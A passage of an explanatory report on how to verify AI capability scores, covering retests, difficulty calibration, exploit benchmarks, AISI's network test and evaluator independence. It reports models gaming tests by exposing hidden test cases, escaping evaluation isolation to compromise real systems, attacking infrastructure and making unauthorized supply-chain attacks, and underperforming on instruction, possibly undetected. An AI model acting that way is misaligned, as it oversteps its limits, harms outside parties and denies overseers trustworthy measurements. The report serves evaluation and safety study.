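The last row shows that even with unlimited new tasks, a retest would detect a 5-point gap only about 68% of the time, because the public benchmark has only 500 tasks and its score therefore has a large standard error.

These figures also assume that the tasks are independent, and many are not. SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its 262 tasks come from only 19 privately written programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of them in a single attempt, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The margin of error would be about 4 points if the 262 tasks were unrelated, but about 15 points if a model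 that solves one version of a program always solves the others. Attempting each task many times makes the score on those tasks more precise, but it doesn't fix this problem because it adds no new tasks.

### Calibrating the difficulty of new tasks

The Z-test assumes that both sets of tasks are equally hard. If the new tasks in the example are 5 points harder for this model, a genuine score would be about 75%, which leaves only 10 points of the gap to explain. *Z* falls to 10 / 6.41, or 1.56, and the result is no longer significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

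An evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty by running both sets on models that can't have seen either, such as models whose training data ends before the public tasks appeared. These runs must also be sealed. Suppose one of these models scores 50% on the public tasks and 45% on the new ones. It can't have memorized the public tasks, so the new tasks are probably harder, although with 60 tasks a 5-point drop could also be chance.

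A change in difficulty affects strong and weak models differently, so the evaluator shouldn't simply subtract those 5 points from the tested model's gap. On the curves that test publishers fit to their questions, ignoring guessing, a shift that lowers a 50% score to 45% would lower an 80% score only to about 77%. The expected drop for the tested model is therefore closer to 3 points than 5. With that correction, *Z* is 1.81, still below the threshold.

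The correction has its own margin of error. If the two models' errors were unrelated, including the reference model's uncertainty in the 5-point version would lower *Z* from 1.56 to 1.07. But some of the errors cancel because both models attempted the same tasks, and a set that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Using several reference models makes the correction more reliable.

A bigger problem is finding suitable reference models. Models trained before the original tasks were published are usually much weaker than the model under test, and if they fail nearly everything in both sets, their scores can't be used to tell which set is harder. People who haven't seen the tasks can be tested instead, but expert time is expensive. Benchmark developers can avoid most of this work by writing all the tasks together and choosing at random which to publish. Any difference in difficulty is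 then due to chance, which the standard errors already include.

Knowing how much scores vary between two supervised tests also helps. Norrøne and Nordmo (2025), in *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, made this comparison for 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces, who took two sets of supervised tests and one set at home. A few candidates' scores differed sharply between the home and supervised tests, but similar differences appeared between the two supervised tests. Without the second supervised test, some of those candidates might have looked like cheats. People evaluating an AI model can make the same check by splitting the new tasks into two sealed sets.

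### GSM1k and the rebuilt ExploitBench

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, an early AI retest of this kind that used new school mathematics problems modelled on the public GSM8K. Matching the new set's difficulty to the public set's isn't enough, because a public set can contain faulty questions, as GSM8K does. A model might score higher on the new set because the new set has fewer errors, which would hide inflation in the public score.

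OpenAI ran a more recent retest with *ExploitBench* (2026), a hacking benchmark published in May. Its tasks use 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the programmers' fix, and must build a working attack. The grader runs each attack several times with the computer's memory arranged differently, so attacks that rely on fixed memory addresses fail.

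There are 16 steps on the way to full control, from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. In OpenAI's version, a model gets credit for each step it achieves in any of five attempts, and full marks if it gains full control even once. When the benchmark came out, eight of the nine AI agents tested usually failed to reach the top two of its five tiers. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

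OpenAI suspected that Astra's knowledge of old flaws had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned 2023 flaw, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to gain full control. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a second set because of these concerns, using 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

| | Original set | New set |
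|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20, from June to August 2026 |
| Target | V8 | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Scoring | Partial credit, combined over five attempts | Success only if the model runs its own code through the specified flaw |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

A gap of 61 points is far too large to be chance, even with 20 tasks. But the two sets are not equivalent tests. The new set gives no partial credit, and OpenAI warns that some of the vulnerabilities in it may not allow an attacker to run code, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

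The number of attempts could matter even more. Neither 39.0% nor 5.5% of 20 is a whole number, so the new scores are probably averages over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws. If it always succeeded on the same flaws and always failed on the others, extra attempts would not raise its score. The change in scoring might therefore explain most of the gap or very little of it.

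Sol's results don't show how much harder the new set is. Its score fell by 67 to 73 points, more than Astra's. If Sol had never seen the original flaws, difficulty and scoring could explain all of Astra's drop, but Sol may have learned about those flaws in training too. A model from before 2023 would be a better comparison, but it would probably fail both sets.

Still, in the retest Astra exploited some flaws that became public only after its knowledge cutoff, and it found and used two that nobody had reported before. Memorized attacks can't explain either result, so both are useful evidence of Astra's ability. The retest undermines the claim that Astra can exploit every such flaw, but Astra kept a large lead over Sol, which supports the claim that it is the better of the two at this kind of hacking.

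### Finding the cause of a gap

If the two sets are equally hard and chance is an unlikely explanation, a lower retest score means that the first score doesn't generalize to new tasks under the controlled conditions. It doesn't identify the cause, because a verification test usually changes the tasks and the conditions together. Rerunning the public tasks in a sealed environment separates the two. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 74% on that rerun:

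| Comparison | Drop | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, open (80%) to sealed (74%) | 6 points | Looking up solutions, or losing legitimate use of the web |
| Sealed, public tasks (74%) to new tasks (65%) | 9 points | Training exposure, harder tasks, or a scaffold tuned to the public tasks |

If the evaluator attributes 3 of the 9 points to difficulty after calibration, the 6 left for training exposure and tuning are about one standard error, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that either had any effect. An evaluator needs many more tasks to separate the causes of a gap than to detect the gap.

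The second score can also be the misleading one. In the Norwegian study, 5% of candidates reported technical problems or interruptions during the home test, and an AI retest can have similar faults, such as a missing software package. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, about as large a drop as the one in the example. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

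A gap is even weaker evidence of intent, because a model may have learned the answers from ordinary web pages without its developer noticing. Aguado and colleagues warn that even for people, a significant *Z* may not be strong enough evidence of cheating to reject a candidate. The Spanish procedure didn't depend on proving cheating, because flagged candidates received the score from their longer supervised test.

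## Reporting a doubtful score and using it in a safety decision

The Spanish employer could settle a doubtful score by asking the candidate 20 more questions. AI evaluators often have to publish before anyone has settled the doubt, and their readers may be about to buy the model or decide whether it is safe to release. Those readers should choose which figure to use based on which mistake would be worse for them.

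### Unequal costs

If a coding score is too high, customers get a weaker product than they paid for, while a hacking score that is too high may lead the developer to restrict a model needlessly, which hinders legitimate users. OpenAI expected its safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. But a developer that lowers a hacking score too far may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, which is usually much worse. Counting every flagged pass as a failure, which is strict when scoring a product, is therefore lenient in a danger test.

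Suppose that restricting a harmless model costs *R*, clearing a dangerous one costs *D*, and the probability that this model is dangerous is *p*. On average, restricting it is cheaper whenever

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *D*).

If *D* is 20 times *R*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so an assessor should restrict even a model that is probably harmless. Nobody can measure *D* or *R* precisely, but the threshold stays low as long as *D* is much larger than *R*. It is about 9% if *D* is 10 times *R* and about 1% if it is 100 times.

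### A lower and an upper bound

An evaluator who can't rerun the flagged tasks can report the clean solve rate as a lower bound and the overall pass rate as an upper bound. In the earlier example of 500 tasks, these were 51% and 60%. Given those bounds, a buyer who needs a model that solves 55% of such tasks shouldn't count on this one. A developer whose safety rules require stricter controls at 55% should apply them.

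| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Is the product good enough to buy? | Clean solves |
| Is model A better than model B? | A's clean solves against all of B's passes |
| Has the model definitely reached a danger level? | Clean solves |
| Is the model definitely below a danger level? | All passes, with an allowance for better scaffolds and bigger budgets |

If the danger level lies between the two bounds, developers can't use the test to answer either of the last two questions, and they have to decide by weighing the consequences of each choice. For example, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level for dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework. It stepped up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards without waiting for a firm answer.

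A score that counts every pass can also be too low to serve as an upper bound, because a model may waste an attempt on a shortcut that fails. In the dreadnode experiment, the unwarned models tried a shortcut and failed in about 89 of their 506 attempts. If they could have solved all 89 without a shortcut, their score would have been 59% instead of 41.5%. This assumption is extreme, but anyone who wants to show that a model is safe should either make it or rerun those attempts.

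### The measure behind METR's estimates

The bounds can be much further apart than 51% and 60%. For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, they were 11.3 hours and over 270.

These are hours of human work, not of the model's running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR's method is to fit a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

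P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The curve is usually shallow, so a modest change in the success rates can move the halfway point a long way. In this invented example, treating cheating as success adds 20 points on the longest tasks and much less on the short ones:

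| Time a person needs | Success rate, cheating counts as failure | Success rate, cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 70% |
| Estimated horizon | About 15 hours | About 220 hours |

The 220-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the example takes longer than 16 hours. METR's figure of over 270 hours has the same weakness.

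Someone deciding whether to give GPT-5.6 Sol a long task should use the 11.3 hours, or even the 5 hours at the bottom of its confidence interval. But the measurement gives no usable upper bound for showing that the model is not dangerous, so METR based its safety conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and so would not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

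The benchmark scores are stronger evidence than the trend. Cheating and leaked answers usually raise a model's scores, so unremarkable scores are fairly reassuring, provided OpenAI's testing brought out the model's full capabilities. The trend is less reassuring because an assessor is looking for a model that breaks it.

### When the shortcut is itself a dangerous ability

If a model passes a hacking challenge by downloading a published answer, the pass shows that it can search the web. If it breaks into the computer where the evaluator keeps the answers, it has still failed the challenge but has demonstrated hacking. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which takes more skill than a web search but doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended company.

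The clearest case is a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking evaluations in 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target that company. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) describes the purpose as cheating on a benchmark. An evaluator should give no credit for benchmark tasks solved this way. But for a safety assessor, the break-in is better evidence than the benchmark, because the targets were real systems and no test designer had planted a way in.

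It helps to ask whether the same action would work against a target outside the test. Disabling a check in one's own copy of a program, as o4-mini did, harms nobody else. A published attack is less clear-cut, because criminals use them on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Looking up the attack is contamination if the claim is that a model can discover new flaws, but it may be part of the danger if the claim is that the model could help an unskilled criminal.

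A failed break-in attempt can be good evidence that a model won't stay within its limits, even though it is weak evidence of ability. In the July incident at AISI, agents acted without permission against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of one hacking challenge, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model facing the hardest tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, both without their usual safeguards. That comparison measures behaviour, so it doesn't show that Astra is less able to break in, and it may not apply to other situations. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. METR adds that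 a sharp fall in detected misbehaviour could be a bad sign if models have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators should therefore count an attempt that uses this kind of shortcut as a failure in the task score, and separately report what the model attacked, which defences it got past and whether anyone had given it permission.

### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a strong result from a test that contained a mistake. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this network had no planted route and that experts had reviewed its security design.

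Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login credentials. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the model had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the company's research division. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in place of the password itself. AISI gave the models only this objective.

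| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A mistake in a router let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI still held that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

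OpenAI's framework has two routes to that rating. A model can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. Or it can take a high-level goal, devise a new strategy and carry out the whole attack on a hardened target. AISI's argument concerns the second route, which has four parts:

| Part of the criterion | Evidence from Zero Energy | Weakness |
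|---|---|---|
| Only a high-level goal | The models received no plan or hints | The goal was narrow |
| A new strategy | They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools | What counts as new is partly AISI's judgment |
| A hardened target | Expert-reviewed design, no planted route, automated protection | No security team, some Windows protections switched off, no security updates from September 2026 or later |
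| The whole attack | They went from no credentials to the administrator's hash | The router error let them skip the outer machines |

The router error weakens the last part most. If "the whole attack" includes getting in from outside, Zero Energy didn't measure it. Starting from a foothold is still realistic, because real attackers often get one by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, and security firms routinely test companies from that point. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

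Forging the connections could also count as cheating under CAISI's definition, since it exploits a gap between the test AISI intended and the one it built. But it is the kind of thing an attacker would do on a badly configured network, so it is still evidence of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on this network every time, so the error did not make it easy.

The result is easier to credit to the models than to interpret. The network was new, the internet was off and nobody helped, so memorized solutions, look-up or human guidance are unlikely to explain it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing if its true success rate were below 78%. But all 12 attacks were on one small network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on others.

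An assessor needs other tests for that. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports more mixed results. On challenges that use real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 39% at the "Hard" level, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the "Elite" level.

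Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI also described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for attacks that start from a foothold, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could only have added to what the models showed. But the test didn't establish any minimum ability to break in from outside or hide from a security team, so the description is wrong for those tasks.

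AISI's conclusion is reasonable if "supports" means that the result adds to the evidence. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, partly because of the browser and operating system attacks, so the rating doesn't depend on Zero Energy. The rating leads to stronger safeguards, and wrongly removing them would do more harm than wrongly keeping them, so doubt about one of the rating's four parts is a poor reason to remove them. The same result would only weakly support a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into an ordinary company from the internet. It also doesn't describe the product on sale, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its hacking safeguards off, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened them for the launch.

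### Low scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it can't solve Zero Energy. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In separate work, AISI found that raising the compute limit changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve.

Even with the scaffold and budget fixed, a model that fails a few attempts may still succeed fairly often. A model that fails all 12 of its attempts could still have a success rate of 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time.

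A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. If the developer allows it, an evaluator can train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. A large jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. Otherwise, the safest wording is that the model did not solve the task under the stated conditions.

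### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

A developer can benefit from both kinds of doubtful score, so it matters who runs the test and who can edit the report. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

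In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

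In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The power to redact can be almost as important as a veto. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to accept the conclusions without seeing it.

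METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator can repeat a test only if the first has recorded how it was done.

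### What a report has to contain

A reader needs at least the following information to credit a score to the model. If a developer insists on redacting some of it, the report should mark the gap and say whether the conclusion depends on the missing information.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the score is meant to show, and for which decision | GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network from a foothold, which supports strict safeguards |
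| Model | Exact version, safeguards, and any substitute that answered | Pre-release version, hacking safeguards off |
| Tasks | Their source and date, how many are independent, and any check for training exposure | One new network, used for the first time |
| Scaffold and effort | Software, tools, budget, tuning and every attempt, including abandoned ones | 12 runs with a median of 73.1 million tokens; for GPT-6 Astra, one further run cut short by a technical fault |
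| Access | What the model could reach, including by mistake | Internet off, but a router error exposed internal services |
| Human help | Everything people supplied, chose or corrected | The objective only |
| Shortcuts | The definition, how reviewers looked for them and how often they err | Exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids |
| Score | Lower and upper bounds, each with a margin of error | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) if cheating fails; over 270 hours, beyond the reliable range, if it succeeds |
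| Retest | The result on fresh tasks in a sealed run, or a statement that there was none | GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% on newer flaws, after 100% on the original *ExploitBench* |
| Untested conditions | What could make the real ability higher or lower | No security team; a better scaffold might do more |
| Independence | Who ran and paid for the test, and who could edit, delay or block the report | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment |
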